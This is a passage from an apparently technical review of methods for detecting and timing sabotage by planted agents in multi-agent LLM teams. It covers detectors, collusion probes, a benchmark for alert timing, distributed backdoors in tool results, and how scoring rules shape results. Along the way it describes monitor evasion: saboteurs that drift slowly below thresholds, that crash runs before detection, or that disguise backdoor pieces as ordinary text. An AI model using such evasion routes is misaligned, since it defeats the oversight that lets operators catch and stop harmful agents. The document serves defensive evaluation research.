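Most of these percentages are multiples of one sixtieth, so each condition probably had 60 questions. If so, INFA-Guard beat G-Safeguard by two exam questions with either model. Its lead of about eight questions on false memories with GPT-4o-mini is more convincing.

Some of that lead may come from the rewriting. The researchers instruct GPT-4o to give the correct answer as well as remove harmful content, so a stronger model is helping a GPT-4o-mini team solve the problem. G-Safeguard gets no such help. When the researchers removed parts of INFA-Guard one at a time, removing its treatment strategy hurt performance more than removing any other part, including any part of the detector.

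The study's own figures contradict its claim that INFA-Guard had the best results in every setting. Against tool attacks on Qwen3-235B, AgentSafe, a defence that restricts what agents can access, protected the team in 100% of cases, compared with 98.3% for INFA-Guard.

However, INFA-Guard increased the amount of text the models read by only about 7% and the amount they wrote by 9%, while the Inspector increased them by 227% and 75% respectively.

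### Testing a message before delivery

All three detectors work only after the planted agent has sent a message, which is too late if its first message causes another agent to leak a password. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to estimate a message's effect before anyone receives it. *SAIGuard* adds the numbers representing the message to those representing the recipient, then passes them through a graph neural network in which each layer stands for one round of communication. This simulation doesn't run a language model, so it predicts how the numbers would change, not what the agents would write.

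A second network has learned to reconstruct the numbers that clean runs produce. If it reconstructs the simulated result badly, the message is probably unusual. SAIGuard sets the alarm threshold from reconstruction errors in clean runs:

threshold = median error + 3 × 1.4826 × MAD

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of an error from the median. If the median error is 0.10 and the MAD is 0.02, the threshold is about 0.19. The detector raises an alarm if the error for any agent, or for the team as a whole, is above the threshold.

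Shi and colleagues tested three attacks on teams of eight agents, in the same four topologies. Against the false-memory attack, SAIGuard had 99.0% recall and 98.4% precision. These figures are for detecting harmful messages, so they aren't comparable with an AUROC for agents.

Across four types of attack on GPT-4o-mini teams, average task accuracy was 63.8% without a defence, 79.5% with G-Safeguard, 80.1% with XG-Guard and 89.8% with SAIGuard. These results aren't directly comparable, because SAIGuard screens an attack's malicious instructions and replaces them with harmless ones, so the planted agent never becomes hostile. The other detectors have to find an agent that is already hostile.

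The fairest comparison is the attack that alters messages between honest agents, because there SAIGuard has no hostile instructions to intercept. Its lead nearly disappears under this attack, with task accuracy of 89.0%, compared with 88.1% for BlindGuard and 87.0% for XG-Guard. If a saboteur's harmful aim came from its training, SAIGuard would also have no hostile instructions to intercept and could screen only the messages the saboteur sends.

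### Agents that behave well at first

The planted agents in these four studies misbehave from the start. A patient saboteur would build up a good record first, as the hostile assistant did in Musaffar and colleagues' trivia game. DynaTrust, a detector aimed at this kind of agent, updates the trust placed in each agent over time.

Any such method has to decide how much weight to give to past behaviour. INFA-Guard's smoothing of its infection scores illustrates the problem, although it uses them to find misled agents and not patient saboteurs. Each round, it calculates:

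new smoothed score = 0.3 × latest score + 0.7 × old smoothed score

Suppose an agent with a smoothed score of 0.10 starts scoring 0.90 in every round. Its smoothed score rises to 0.34 and then 0.51, so an alarm set at 0.5 would go off only in the second bad round. INFA-Guard therefore also checks for a rise of 0.05 or more, which the first bad round easily produces. A saboteur that changed slowly enough could stay below both limits.

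### New topologies, models and attacks

The detectors appear to transfer well to new topologies. Wang and colleagues trained G-Safeguard on generated graphs of varying density, and it also worked in chains, trees and stars. A version trained on teams of eight reduced attack success from 25.9% to 0% in teams of 20, from 50.8% to 11.5% in teams of 65, and from 22.8% to 2.2% in teams of 80. INFA-Guard did less well in large teams, reducing attack success from 17.3% to 9.2% with 50 agents.

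Good transfer to new topologies doesn't show that a detector has learned anything about topology, because a detector that ignored the links and used only the text would also transfer.

The evidence on new attacks is weaker. XG-Guard and SAIGuard are trained without any attacks, so in principle every attack is new to them. But Pan and colleagues chose different training settings for different attacks, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that a single trained model handles them all. Someone facing an unknown attack couldn't choose settings to suit it.

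The four studies also use mostly the same planted agents. Zhou and colleagues reused the agents' instructions from G-Safeguard for INFA-Guard, and the other two groups followed G-Safeguard's attack settings. A detector could therefore be recognising the style those instructions produce rather than the sabotage. A better test would train a detector on agents that argue for wrong answers, then try it on an agent like the Disruptor in the kitchen, whose messages sound cooperative.

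Results for the same detector differ widely, even when the tests share planted faults. All four groups tested G-Safeguard on teams of GPT-4o-mini agents, using false memories from the same source.

| Study | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, four topologies | 14–19% | 9–11% |
| Pan and colleagues, four topologies | 18–27% | 4–6% |
| Zhou and colleagues (INFA-Guard), random graphs | 38% | 18% |
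| Shi and colleagues, average of four topologies | 51% | 40% |

Some of the difference comes from scoring. Shi and colleagues count an attack as successful when the answer contains the attacker's chosen error, while the first study counts every agent that goes wrong. The rates without a defense also differ almost fourfold, so the tests weren't equally difficult. A new detector's success rate in one study therefore can't be compared with an older detector's rate in another.

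### Whether the links help

Researchers could test whether a detector needs the graph by training it three times on the same conversations, once with the real links, once with no links and once with randomly shuffled links. None of the four studies reports this test, but some of their results are relevant.

Shi and colleagues come closest to measuring how much the links between agents help. When they removed the simulated communication from SAIGuard, its recall fell from 99.0% to 96.7% and its precision from 98.4% to 95.2%. The simulation therefore cuts the share of harmful messages missed from 3.3% to 1.0%, which is a useful gain, but the detector finds nearly all of them without it. Removing the simulation may also remove part of the trained network, so the links may not account for the whole gain.

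Pan and colleagues tested XG-Guard without its word-level part, and the results suggest that the links between agents contribute very little to detection in this version. With tool attacks, AUROC was 0.907 in all four topologies, and with the other kinds of planted agent it varied by less than 0.004 between topologies. An agent in a chain has different neighbours from an agent in a star, so a detector that relied on links should have produced more varied scores. The full version's AUROC varied more, by up to 0.05, but the study doesn't separate the effect of the links from the effect of the words.

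Links between agents can also mislead a detector. Pan and colleagues tested TAM, a method for finding anomalies in other kinds of network. Its AUROC was between 0.44 and 0.71, often close to guessing. TAM assumes that normal members resemble their neighbours. This can fail in a discussion, because honest agents may disagree with one another and a successful saboteur soon has neighbours that agree with it.

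G-Safeguard protected task accuracy better than the Inspector in five of the six rows of the earlier table, but the graph may not be the reason, because G-Safeguard had trained on labelled attacks and the Inspector had only written instructions. A text classifier trained on the same labels would be a fairer comparison, and it might do just as well when the planted agent's own messages are enough to identify it. The links between agents should matter most when several agents make the same false claim and the detector has to work out who started it.

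## Measuring how soon the fault is noticed

Suppose an agent starts leaking passwords at step 4 of a 20-step run. One monitor raises an alert at step 5 and another at step 20. If researchers only record whether each monitor flagged the run, both receive the same perfect score, although the second alert comes too late to stop any of the leaks. To measure delay, researchers have to record the step of each alert and choose a moment to count from.

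### When the clock starts

In an invented example, researchers give a coder hidden instructions before the run begins. The coder behaves well until step 6, when it writes its first deliberately wrong line. A monitor raises an alert at step 9. At step 11, the program goes live and overcharges a customer.

| Clock starts at | Step | Delay of the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Planting | 0 | 9 steps |
| First bad act (the divergence point) | 6 | 3 steps |
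| First harm | 11 | −2 steps |

Counting from the first bad act, at step 6, measures how quickly the monitor notices misbehaviour. Counting from when the saboteur was planted adds the time it spent behaving well, so a saboteur that waits before acting makes any monitor look slow. Counting from the first harm shows whether the alert came early enough to prevent it.

In the kitchen experiment, Heo and colleagues counted from the start of the episode. They kept the planted agent early in the line because cooks further down were idle at first.

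Measuring the delay from the moment the fault is planted can also make a monitor look better than it is. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, studied committees of three to eight agents that talked for four rounds and then voted. From round 1, 2 or 3 onwards, some members had a secret instruction to steer the vote towards the option the evidence didn't support. The monitor was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity instead of its messages. With a threshold set for 1% false alarms, it caught 93% of attempts during the discussion, with a median delay of 0 rounds.

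That clock started when the secret instruction arrived, and the probe seems to have reacted mostly to the instruction itself. It flagged 59% of runs in which the instructed agents made no private deal and didn't vote for the target. When the researchers removed the instruction and the private messages from the model's input, the probe's AUROC for telling colluders from agents that refused to collude fell from 1.00 to 0.61. A delay of zero after planting is therefore weak evidence that the monitor noticed any misbehaviour. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote, so the clock could not have started from a public bad act.

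Measured performance also depends on when scoring stops. A simple rule that flags any vote for the target had an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote, but it could detect nothing before the vote, when an alert might still have changed the outcome.

### Runs with a marked divergence point

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for timing alerts. It contains 9,429 step-by-step records of coding agents, each working alone. In the faulty records, the agent does something like copying passwords to an outside address or giving itself extra permissions, and a label marks the step where it first does so.

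| Part of the benchmark | Faulty | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Training set, in matched pairs | 639 | 639 |
| Large test set | 639 | 7,296 |
| Held-out set, from new types of incident | 108 | 108 |

The researchers collected 127 patterns of misbehaviour from their own work, security databases and incident reports, then had GPT-4o and Claude 3 write the records. No agent carried out the actions in them. The researchers told the model at which step the agent should go wrong. A second model checked the marked step, and human reviewers agreed well on which step it was (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). According to the main text, reviewers examined every record, but the appendix describes a review of the disputed records and a 20% sample of the rest.

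The benchmark has three timing measures. Let r be the divergence point and d the step of the monitor's first alert.

- The Early Intervention Rate is the share of detected faulty runs in which the alert comes at the divergence point or within k steps after it, so that r ≤ d ≤ r + k. The default is k = 3.
- The Intervention Gap is the average of d − r over all faulty runs with an alert. Alerts before the divergence point count as negative.
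- Tokens Saved is the share of the agent's text from the divergence point onwards that an alert stops it from acting on. (Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.) The average covers only runs with an alert at or after the divergence point.

The monitor sees each action before the agent carries it out, so an immediate alert saves 100%.

Five invented faulty runs show how the measures behave. In runs A to C, the faulty part is ten steps of equal length.

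| Run | Delay | Early, with k = 3? | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 steps | Yes | 100% |
| B | 2 steps | Yes | 80% |
| C | 9 steps | No | 10% |
| D | −4 steps | No, a false alarm | Left out |
| E | No alert | Left out | Left out |

The Early Intervention Rate is 2/4, because four runs had an alert and two of those alerts were early. The share of all faulty runs with an early alert is 2/5. Felicia and colleagues calculate this second figure by multiplying the Early Intervention Rate by recall. It is safer for comparing monitors, because a monitor can't improve it by raising no alert on hard cases.

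The Intervention Gap is (0 + 2 + 9 − 4) / 4 = 1.75 steps. Without the false alarm (the −4), it would be 11/3, or about 3.7 steps, so the monitor looks faster for having flagged an agent before it had done anything wrong. Tokens Saved is 63%, but would be 38% if runs D and E counted as zero.

### High recall with timing no better than chance

Felicia and colleagues tested four monitors on the 216 held-out records.

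| Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate | Early rate (k = 3) | Mean gap | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StaticGuard: 847 text patterns | 86.1% | 77.8% | 0.23 | −5.0 steps | 78.9% |
| ConstraintGuard: 23 kinds of rule | 24.1% | 25.0% | 0.08 | −5.3 steps | Too few cases |
| LLMJudge: GPT-4.1-mini | 95.4% | 5.6% | 0.89 | −0.4 steps | 91.2% |
| HybridGuard: patterns, then the judge if unsure | 75.9% | 44.4% | 0.40 | −2.7 steps | 87.5% |

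StaticGuard, the pattern-based guardrail, had an early rate of 0.23, slightly below the 0.24 that flagging every run at a random step would give. Its recall was respectable, but more than three-quarters of its alerts came before the agent had done anything wrong, because its patterns also match ordinary code. It flagged nearly as many clean runs as faulty ones, so most of its alerts would be false wherever faults are rare.

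StaticGuard tended to fire too soon, even though its early rate was equal to chance. The mean gap for its alerts was −5.0 steps, compared with −3.0 for random steps. The scoring rules count only the first alert in each run, so if a pattern matches harmless code at step 2, a later match on the real violation at step 7 doesn't count. The result therefore shows that StaticGuard's first alert is a poor signal for stopping an agent, but not that its patterns fail to recognise violations.

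The judge did much better, although the fixed three-step window makes its task easier in short runs. The records have 3 to 20 steps. If the researchers drew the lengths and divergence points evenly, as they describe, about 44% of faulty runs end within three steps of the divergence point. In those runs, no alert can come too late, though it can still come too soon. This may partly explain why the judge's early rate on a larger set was 0.71 in runs of up to 8 steps and 0.47 in runs of 15 or more.

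The judge did worse overall on that larger set of 1,278 training records, with an early rate of 0.59, recall of about 62% and a false-positive rate of 36.4%. StaticGuard had an early rate of 0.26 and a false-positive rate of only 18.6%. Felicia and colleagues explain that these records share templates with the ones used to develop the patterns, which favours StaticGuard. They also write that the monitors rank in the same order on both sets, but the order differs for false positives. When they widened the window to ten steps, StaticGuard's early rate on this set rose to 0.58, so more than half of its alerts came at or after the divergence point. The judge led on timing at every window from 1 to 10 steps, but the size of that lead and the number of false alarms depend heavily on the records.

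Three security engineers who read 100 faulty records reached an early rate of 0.92 by consensus. They saw no clean records, so we don't know how often they would have raised a false alarm.

### Runs that end without an alert

An average delay leaves out every run in which the monitor missed the fault. A monitor that catches only the three most obvious faults out of ten, each after one step, will look faster than one that catches all ten after an average of five steps.

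Medical researchers face the same problem when a study ends with some patients still alive. They know only that those patients survived at least that long. Statisticians call such cases censored. *Accurate Evaluation of Quickest Changepoint Detectors via Non-parametric Survival Analysis* (Miyagawa and Ebihara, 2026) applies the standard medical method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, to systems that watch a stream of data for a sudden change. A run in which the system misses the change counts as undetected for as long as it lasted and then drops out of the calculation.

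The method tracks the share of runs that are still undetected. Whenever an alert occurs, it multiplies that share by

1 − (alerts at this delay) / (runs still going without an alert)

In the earlier example of five runs, the method leaves out run D because its alert came before the divergence point. We assume that run E, the miss, ended five steps after its divergence point.

| Steps after divergence | Runs still going without an alert | Event | Share still undetected |
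|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | Alert in run A | 3/4 = 75% |
| 2 | 3 | Alert in run B | 75% × 2/3 = 50% |
| 5 | 2 | Run E ends | 50% |
| 9 | 1 | Alert in run C | 0% |

The average delay is the area under this curve, which is 2 × 0.75 + 7 × 0.5 = 5.0 steps. Averaging only the three correct alerts gives 3.7 steps.

If run E had lasted 12 steps instead, the curve would have levelled off at 25%. The full average delay would then be unknown, because it would depend on what happened after step 12. Researchers can still report the average up to that point, called the restricted mean, which is 5.75 steps here. *Many Steps into One* (2026), a study of agents whose stored routines can go out of date, reports the median delay from the curve, the restricted mean and the share still undetected at the end. Together, these measures show how fast a monitor is and how much it misses. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn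 Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) handles a 20-step limit in the same way, but it times an agent's decision to end an episode.

In simulations where Miyagawa and Ebihara knew the true delay, their estimate was closer to it than the average delay over detected runs, especially when runs were short and varied in length. The method assumes that runs end for reasons unrelated to how close the monitor is to raising an alert. A saboteur could break this assumption by crashing the team's program just as its teammates grow suspicious. Miyagawa and Ebihara warn that the error grows sharply when runs end just before detection.

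Leaving out runs like D can also make a monitor that raises constant false alarms look fast, because this excludes most of its runs and the few that remain may show short delays. Miyagawa and Ebihara therefore pair the average delay with the average time to a false alarm, which they estimate with a similar curve. A more sensitive threshold usually shortens both times.

### Timing an attack spread across a team

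*Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) measures how soon a backdoor is detected in a team of agents. A manager divides each request among three specialists, which work at the same time and look up information with tools. The researchers tampered only with the tools, so the agents do their normal work throughout. Four tool results each carry one encrypted piece of a hidden program. After the run, software outside the team collects the pieces and tries to run the program.

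The study covers 2,082 runs, averaging 14 steps each, on five openly available models. In 1,101 runs, no piece arrived. In 553, pieces arrived but the program failed to assemble or run, and in 428 the attack succeeded. For each attack, the researchers recorded when the first and fourth pieces arrived. Assembly always came after the last step.

After every step, a detector reads the run so far and estimates the probability that it is an attack. The first-detection step is the first one at which this probability passes a threshold. A detector trained on complete runs gave these results:

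| Threshold | Attacks flagged | Median first-detection step | Median steps left | Flagged, no pieces | Flagged, pieces but failed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.1% | 8 | 5 | 0.4% | 30.7% |
| 0.75 | 94.9% | 9 | 4 | 0.2% | 15.2% |
| 0.9 | 86.0% | 11 | 3 | 0.2% | 7.1% |

A stricter threshold gives fewer false alarms but later and rarer alerts. The same threshold can't be used to compare two detectors, because a score of 0.5 may mean different things for each. Fernandez Arias and colleagues therefore set the same false-alarm limit for every detector, about 1% of the runs without any pieces. Each detector used the most sensitive threshold that stayed within this limit on the training data.

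On this budget, a detector trained on partial runs flagged 99.5% of attacks, typically at the first step and with a median of 12 steps left. It flagged 1.1% of the runs without pieces. The published rates imply that it also flagged about 80% of the runs in which pieces arrived but the attack failed. The study counts these as false alarms because it labels runs by outcome, but they are correct alerts if the fault begins when the first piece arrives.

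The researchers also checked for alerts that came before the first piece, which could only be lucky guesses. These made up 0.5% of detections for the detector trained on complete runs, 0.9% for the one trained on partial runs, and none for a detector that read only the latest tool result. These rates are much lower than StaticGuard's, but the test was also easier. The partial-run detector usually fired at step 1 and hardly ever before the first piece, so that piece must have arrived at step 1 in about half of the attacks. In those runs, the detector could not have fired too early.

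The early alerts depended on the pieces being conspicuous, since encrypted text looks random and makes a tool result longer. The researchers rewrote the pieces in the recorded runs as ordinary English words and stopped the detector from using text length. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector trained on complete runs still flagged 98.6% of attacks, but its median first detection moved from step 7 to step 12. When false alarms were limited to 1%, the detector trained on partial runs flagged only 44.4% of attacks, and the one that read a single tool result flagged 30.4%. A detection rate near 100% can therefore result from a threshold that allows too many false alarms.

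In the same test at a threshold of 0.5, only 22.3% of attacks raised an alert before the fourth piece arrived. The study can still describe nearly all the alerts as timely because the program is assembled only after the run ends, so any alert during the run comes before assembly. If the program could assemble itself as soon as the last piece arrived, more than three-quarters of these attacks would succeed before any alert. The researchers scored recorded runs and did not test whether an alert would lead anyone to stop the team in time.

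### Clocks for noticing, naming and containing

Researchers measuring detection time in a team also have to choose a unit of time. The 12 remaining steps in the backdoor study include every agent's steps, so three specialists working at once could finish them in about four turns each. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) points out that teams without fixed turns have no shared rounds, because one agent may act several times while another is idle. Reporting minutes as well as steps would make such teams easier to compare.

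Team size also affects the measured delay if a fault counts as noticed once any teammate complains. Suppose each teammate has a 10% chance of raising a false alarm in a given round, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false alarm in that round is 27% with three teammates and 61% with nine, so the larger team will seem to notice faults sooner even if its members are no more perceptive.

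After noticing a fault, the team still has to identify the faulty agent and cut it off. In the example of the coder that goes wrong at step 6, suppose the monitor identifies the coder as the faulty agent at step 12 and the team cuts it off at step 14.

| Event | Step | Delay from the first bad act |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor notices a problem | 9 | 3 steps |
| Program overcharges a customer | 11 | 5 steps |
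| Monitor names the coder | 12 | 6 steps |
| Team cuts the coder off | 14 | 8 steps |

The customer still pays too much, although the monitor noticed the problem two steps earlier.

Mohsin and Rahman score how accurately the monitor names the colluders separately from whether it raises the alarm. They divide the number of agents on both the monitor's list of suspects and the true list of colluders by the number on at least one of the lists. If two agents collude and the monitor names one of them plus an innocent agent, the score is 1/3. Their best method scored 1.00 before the vote, while the best language model that read only the public conversation scored 0.29. As with the alarm, the perfect score mostly reflects which agents had received the instruction.

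When an honest agent picks up the fault from a teammate, the delay in detecting that agent should be counted from when it first shows the fault. INFA-Guard, the detector by Zhou and colleagues, checks for attackers and infected agents separately at every turn. If a saboteur makes a false claim in round 1 and a teammate first repeats it in round 3, an alert about the teammate in round 4 has a delay of one round, not three.

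Even after an alert, stopping an agent takes time because the stop command has to reach it. *Airlock* (2026) tests this in a home-automation team where a faulty schedule reaches an assistant that controls lamps. When the alert came 15 seconds after the assistant started work and nobody acted on it, 13 faulty lamp commands per run still went through. The preventable commands began within seconds of the alert, but the slowest 1% of control messages to the busiest part of the system took about 2.3 seconds or longer. Shutting down the whole system would also have stopped another agent that controlled different devices and had never read the schedule. A team experiment therefore needs to record how much unaffected work a response interrupts, as well as how soon it stops the fault.

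## How red-team and blue-team scoring changes the result

After recording every alert and its timing, researchers still have to decide which runs to include and which alerts to count as correct. These decisions can change a published result as much as the choice of monitor can. The red team plants and runs the saboteur, the blue team tries to detect or contain it, and both will adapt to whatever these scoring rules reward.

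### One set of runs, several results

Suppose researchers run a team 1,000 times and plant an agent in 100 of those runs. The planted agent does harm in 80 of those runs and nothing in the other 20. A monitor reads all 1,000 runs.

| Type of run | Runs | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted agent does harm | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Planted agent does nothing | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Clean | 900 | 45 | 855 |

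The researchers could truthfully report any of these results:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, harmful runs only | 60 / 80 | 75% |
| Recall, all planted runs | 65 / 100 | 65% |
| Precision, if flagging an inert plant is correct | 65 / 110 | 59% |
| Precision, if flagging an inert plant is a false alarm | 60 / 110 | 55% |
| Undetected harm, share of planted runs | 20 / 100 | 20% |
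| Undetected harm, share of harmful runs | 20 / 80 | 25% |
| Accuracy, share of all verdicts that are right | 920 / 1,000 | 92% |

Problems arise when a study mixes red-team and blue-team scoring. A paper that reported 75% recall and 59% precision would leave inert plants out of the recall figure but count them as catches in the precision figure. Accuracy is the least informative measure here, because a monitor that never raised an alert would score 90%.

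None of these measures accounts for timing. If 30 of the 60 alerts in harmful runs came before the damage, and each one stopped the planted agent, the monitor would have prevented harm in 30 of 80 harmful runs, or 37.5%, which is half its 75% recall on the same runs.

### How common the fault is

Precision also depends on the base rate, which the researchers choose when they decide how many runs to corrupt. If b is the base rate, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate, then

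precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

The monitor in the example has 65% recall over all planted runs and a 5% false-positive rate. In 10,000 runs, it would give these results:

| Base rate | Correct alerts | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,250 | 250 | 93% |
| 10% | 650 | 450 | 59% |
| 1% | 65 | 495 | 12% |

More than half of the alerts are correct only if b, the share of runs that contain a saboteur, is greater than f / (r + f), which is about 7% for this monitor. Researchers have good reason to plant a saboteur in half of their runs, because this lets them measure recall and false alarms equally quickly. But precision measured that way is a poor estimate of precision in a workplace where one run in a hundred contains a saboteur.

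Felicia and colleagues account for the rarity of faulty runs in StepShield, their benchmark for the timing of alerts. They measured recall and false-positive rates on equal numbers of faulty and clean records, then calculated precision for a base rate of 8.1%. Precision was 0.60 for the language-model judge and 0.089 for StaticGuard, the monitor that matches text patterns. In 1,000 runs at that base rate, the judge would raise 77 correct alerts and 51 false ones, while StaticGuard would raise 70 correct alerts and 715 false ones.

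Both figures count an alert in a faulty run as correct even if it came before the agent did anything wrong. The published rates also allow a stricter calculation that counts an alert as correct only if it comes at the first bad step or within the next three steps.

| Monitor | Precision, half of runs faulty | Precision, 8.1% faulty | Precision, 8.1% faulty, timely alerts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMJudge | 94% | 60% | 53% |
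| StaticGuard | 53% | 9% | 2% |

The judge's 60% precision is also uncertain because it depends on a false-positive rate of 5.6%, which comes from only six false alarms in 108 clean records. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 12%, which would put precision between 76% and 42%.

The 8.1% base rate is also open to question. Felicia and colleagues got it by adding 6,657 harmless records to 639 faulty ones and their 639 clean counterparts. They call this conservative because other sources report failure rates of 24% or more. But those rates come mostly from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, so they are weak evidence of how often agents go wrong in ordinary use. At a base rate of 1%, the judge's precision would be about 15%.

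### Making the monitor name someone

Some experiments rule out false alarms by telling the observer that there is a culprit. For example, the auditor that Laws and colleagues built for teams without a leader always had to name an agent. They describe its instructions as allowing for at most one hostile agent, but the instructions they print specify exactly one.

If it examined all 1,000 runs in the invented data set and kept its 97% accuracy, it would name at most 97 of the 100 planted agents and accuse an innocent agent in each of the 900 clean runs. Its precision would be below 10%.

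The auditor would be more precise if users called it only when something seemed wrong, as Laws and colleagues intend. In their study, clean teams running on GPT-6.1-sol failed 9% of the time, which would mean 81 failures in the 900 clean runs. If users requested an audit after those failures and after the 80 harmful runs, the auditor would name about 78 saboteurs and at least 81 innocent agents, for a precision of about 48%.

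A fairer test would let the auditor answer "nobody" and would include clean runs that failed. These are harder for the auditor to judge than successful clean runs because they contain real mistakes that could look like sabotage.

The score also depends on how many agents the auditor may name. The study's overall recall of 98% counts an answer as fully correct when the auditor blames two agents and one of them is the culprit. In a team of four, two agents picked at random would include the culprit half the time, twice as often as one agent picked at random.

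### Flagging a fixed number of agents

XG-Guard, the detector that Pan and colleagues trained on clean conversations, labels the three agents with the highest suspicion scores as attackers. The researchers used the same budget as earlier work so that every detector had the same number of chances. This makes the comparison between detectors fair, but it partly determines how many mistakes each one makes. In a team of eight, even a detector that ranks the agents perfectly can do no better than this:

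| Planted agents in the team | Recall | Precision | Honest agents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not defined | 0% | 3 |
| 1 | 100% | 33% | 2 |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 5 | 60% | 100% | 0 |

A budget of three is ideal only when a team contains three planted agents. Pan and colleagues don't say how many attackers their teams contained, so readers can't tell how well the budget suited the test.

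If each team in the invented data set had eight members, this rule would produce 3,000 flags over 1,000 runs. At most 100 could be correct, so precision could not exceed 3.3%. Even a detector with a perfect AUROC of 1.0 could not exceed this limit, so AUROC would not reveal the problem.

The alternative is a suspicion threshold, which lets the number of flags vary and can produce none for a clean team. Researchers need clean runs to set the threshold and measure how often it raises false alarms.

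### Culprits or victims

When a planted agent persuades a teammate to repeat a false claim, researchers have to decide whether flagging that teammate is a catch or a false alarm. Zhou and colleagues, who built the detector INFA-Guard, point out that earlier work differs on this. Some studies count only the planted agents. Others judge agents by whether their answers are right or how unusual they look, which groups culprits with the teammates they misled.

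Suppose a team of eight has one planted agent, two teammates it has misled and five unaffected members. A monitor flags the planted agent and one of the misled teammates.

| Agents that count as true cases | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planted agent only | 1 / 1 = 100% | 1 / 2 = 50% | 1 / 7 = 14% |
| The planted agent and both misled teammates | 2 / 3 = 67% | 2 / 2 = 100% | 0 / 5 = 0% |

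Counting only the planted agent as a correct detection penalises a monitor for flagging another agent that is actively spreading a false claim. Counting all three does not reward the monitor for distinguishing the source from the agents it misled, even though the team might remove the source and only correct the others. INFA-Guard gives each agent two scores, so researchers could report recall and precision for each group.

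Interpreting the second group would still require clean runs, in which nobody is trying to mislead the team. On question-answering tasks, an honest agent counts as infected if it changes a right answer to a wrong one, which can also happen in clean runs. Measuring how often it does would show how much of the apparent infection is ordinary error.

The result can also depend on whether a study scores agents or tasks. In the same study, on exam questions with GPT-4o-mini, the Inspector (the message-correcting agent) cut the share of agents that behaved wrongly from 41.0% to 19.2%. But the share of tasks on which the majority of agents got the right answer rose only from 60.0% to 62.7%.

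Such a gap can arise when wrong answers cluster. If two members of a five-agent team are wrong on each of ten questions, 40% of individual answers are wrong but the majority is always right. If three members are wrong on four of the questions and nobody is wrong on the rest, only 24% of individual answers are wrong but the majority is wrong on 40% of the questions. Studies should report individual agents' answers when measuring contagion and the team's answers when measuring whether the team can still do its job.

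### Counting only successful attacks

Fernandez Arias and colleagues studied distributed backdoors, in which tampered tools deliver pieces of a hidden program. They label runs by outcome, so only the 428 successful attacks count as unsafe, and the 553 runs in which pieces arrived but the attack failed count as safe.

The detector trained on partial runs caught 99.5% of the successful attacks, but it also flagged 27.6% of all the runs labelled safe. The published rates are enough to calculate what the results would have been if every run that received a piece had counted as a true case.

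| Measure | Only successful attacks count | Every run with a piece counts |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 428 | 981 |
| Recall | 99.5% | About 89% |
| False-positive rate | 27.6% | 1.1% |
| Precision | About 48% | About 99% |

The detector raised the same alerts in both columns. The left-hand column shows how well it predicts completed attacks. The right-hand column is more useful for judging a monitor that must act during a run, before anyone knows whether the attack will succeed. Fernandez Arias and colleagues publish the separate false-alarm rates that make this comparison possible.

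Neither column covers every run the researchers tried to attack. If the agents called none of the tampered tools, no piece of the attack reached them and the run was counted as clean.

Counting only successful attacks also weights the 99.5% recall toward the models where the attack worked best. Among runs that received a piece, the attack succeeded 72.1% of the time with Gemma 4 and 14.5% of the time with Qwen2.5. If each of the five models had about the same number of such runs, about a third of the successful attacks came from Gemma 4 and only 7% from Qwen2.5.

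Laws and colleagues also select runs, but they do so when measuring damage. They report that a saboteur trying to give the user a wrong answer succeeded 100% of the time. This figure includes only runs in which the clean team had solved the same puzzle and the saboteur received the task. With GPT-6.1-sol, the clean team had solved the puzzle in 91 of 100 runs, and the saboteur received the task in 71% of those, so it ruined about 65 of the 100 planned runs. With the weaker Qwen3.8-27B, the clean team had solved the puzzle in only 38 runs, and the saboteur received the task in 61% of those, so the 100% figure is based on about 23 runs.

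The first filter is meant to stop the saboteur from getting credit for puzzles the team would have failed anyway, but it can't do so fully. A team that solves 38% of its puzzles probably solves some of them by luck. In the extreme case, where luck decides every result, 62% of the successful runs would fail if repeated without a saboteur. The study's measure would count all of those failures as successful attacks.

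The real figure is probably much lower, because some puzzles are easier than others and the team will solve those again. Still, chance may partly explain why attacks on answers succeeded at least as often with Qwen as with GPT-6.1-sol. Laws and colleagues suggest instead that a weaker model is easier to derail. A second set of clean runs on the same puzzles would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

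### What the red team gets credit for

A red team that tries several saboteurs will keep the one that scores best, so the scoring rule affects which saboteur the monitor faces. Laws and colleagues list several aims an attacker may have besides doing harm, such as getting an honest agent to do the harm, keeping to normal patterns of delegation, and leaving the final answer correct. Their results for three kinds of saboteur show how these aims can conflict. The last column multiplies the published rates, which assumes that the auditor is equally good at naming the saboteur whether or not the attack works.

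| What the saboteur does | Task ruined | Saboteur named | Task ruined and saboteur not named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the user a wrong answer | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Has another agent give a wrong answer | 86% | 99% | About 1% |
| Passes on a false intermediate result | 46% | 83% | About 8% |

A red team rewarded only for harm would choose the first saboteur, and the auditor would look perfect. If the team were instead rewarded for harm that nobody traces, it would choose the third, even though that saboteur ruins fewer than half as many tasks.

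Rewarding stealth alone has a different flaw, because the easiest way to avoid detection is to do nothing. In the invented data set, 75% of the planted agents that do nothing escape the monitor, compared with 25% of the harmful ones. A red team that picked its saboteur by this score would test the monitor on an agent that never sabotages anything.

The result also depends on what counts as harm. When a saboteur targeted the stored memories of every other agent, it obtained 93% of them, but the team still solved 90% of its puzzles, compared with 91% in clean runs. A score based on wrong answers would show almost no harm.

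### The best attempt and the average attempt

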